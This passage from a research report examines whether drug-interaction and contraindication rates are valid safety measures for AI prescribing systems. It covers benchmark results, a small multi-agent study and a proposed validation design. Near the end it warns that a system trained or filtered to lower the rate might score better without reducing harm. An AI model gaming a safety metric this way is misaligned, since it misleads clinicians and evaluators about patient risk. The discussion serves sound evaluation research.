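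The model's help seemed to make pharmacists worse at finding dosing errors. They found 52% of these errors without it and 43% with it. Ong and colleagues suggest that the model had learned dosing advice that was outdated or from other regions.

RxEval, the 2026 benchmark described earlier, includes dose and route in its answers. Chen and colleagues tested 16 models and counted how often each chose exactly the right set of drug, dose and route combinations. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so 46.1% of the time. A physician checked 95 of the wrong options and judged 96.8% of them clearly inappropriate for the patient, so a wrong choice is usually a prescribing error. The score doesn't measure how much harm would follow, since an unnecessary laxative and a tenfold overdose of insulin would both count as one mistake.

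### Has anyone compared the rates with clinical judgement?

*Lessons Learned from Evaluation of LLM based Multi-agents in Safer Therapy Recommendation* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study, but it is small. It tested four language models on four invented patients, each with several medical conditions. Each model was used in three ways, giving 12 treatment plans per patient: with a simple prompt, with step-by-step instructions, and as a team of simulated specialists.

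Wu and colleagues counted the interactions and contraindications in each plan. They also compared the plan with an expert answer and had a clinician judge any extra recommendations. Correctness is the share of scored recommendations that were right, and completeness is the share of expected actions that the plan included.

They don't test whether the counts predict the judgements, but their results for one patient allow a rough check. He was a 70-year-old man with kidney disease, high blood pressure and atrial fibrillation.

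| Interactions in the plan | Number of plans | Average number of drugs | Average correctness | Average completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

Plans with fewer interactions were more often correct, while completeness barely changed. But these plans also contained fewer drugs, so a count of drugs would have predicted correctness just as well. The sample was also small, with only 12 plans from four models, all for a single patient.

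A second patient's case shows that the counts can miss errors and omissions. He had a recent heart stent and needed urgent surgery, so the expert answer was to stop clopidogrel five days beforehand and give a short-acting anti-clotting drug in its place. All 12 plans had zero interactions and contraindications, yet three did not correctly recommend stopping clopidogrel, and completeness ranged from 33% to 92%.

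Like the example patient, a third patient was taking warfarin while being treated with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a urinary infection. The expert answer allowed the doctor either to change the antibiotic or to keep both drugs, lower the warfarin dose by 10% to 20% and test her clotting after three to five days. An interaction rate penalises only the second option, and gives it the same score as the plans from the simple prompt, which kept both drugs without adjusting the dose.

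### How could researchers test the rates?

A convincing study would have many systems write regimens for the same patients, then compare the rates with the harm that clinicians expect. It could use 100 hospital patients and 20 systems, which would give 2,000 regimens:

1. The researchers choose one moment in each patient's stay and give every system the full record up to that point, including notes and test results.
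2. Each system proposes a complete regimen with doses, routes and monitoring. Some systems take part twice, with and without an interaction filter.
3. A pharmacist and a doctor read each regimen separately, without knowing which system wrote it. They judge how likely it is to harm the patient and how badly, including harm from missing drugs.
4. A different team calculates the interaction and contraindication rates, along with the number of drugs and flags.

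Reviewing each regimen twice would take 4,000 reviews. The clinician in the NHS evaluation reviewed 277 patients in about two months, so if each regimen took as long to review as one of those patients, 14 or 15 clinicians could finish in about the same time.

The main outcome could be the share of a system's regimens that both reviewers expect to cause at least moderate harm. If drug interaction and contraindication rates are useful for ranking systems, systems with higher rates should also have a larger share of these harmful regimens.

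With five systems, even a correlation of 0.8 could easily be due to chance. With 20, the 95% confidence interval for the same correlation would run from about 0.55 to 0.92.

There is no agreed threshold for how strongly the rates must correlate with harm to be trusted. A correlation of 0.5 would mean that the rate accounts for only 25% of the variation in harm between systems, too little to choose between two similar ones. A reasonable minimum would be a confidence interval entirely above 0.7, where the rate accounts for about half of the variation. With 20 systems, the measured correlation would have to be at least 0.87 to meet that minimum.

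Interaction and contraindication rates could correlate strongly with harm just because some systems propose more drugs, which can raise both. Researchers should therefore check whether the rates predict harm better than the number of drugs does. They should also compare different regimens for the same patient, because complicated patients tend to have more flags and more problems whatever the system proposes.

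Comparing the systems with and without a filter is the most demanding test, because a rate that tracks harm well among ordinary systems might stop doing so once developers train or filter a system to lower it. If the filter halves the interaction rate but reviewers expect as much harm as before, the lower rate is not evidence of greater safety.

If the rates passed these tests, a trial could measure actual injuries. Hospitals would randomly assign patients to advice from the filtered or the unfiltered system, and a pharmacist would approve every prescription. A program could search the records for warning signs, such as a clotting test result that rises after a patient on warfarin starts an antibiotic, so that reviewers wouldn't have to read every record. In intensive care, reviewers read 237 records selected this way and confirmed that a drug interaction had injured 155 of the patients.

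Such a trial would have to be large. Opioid interactions harmed about 1% of the patients in Young and colleagues' study. If the same share applied here, the trial would need about 4,700 patients in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%, and about 35,000 in each group to detect a fall to 0.8%.
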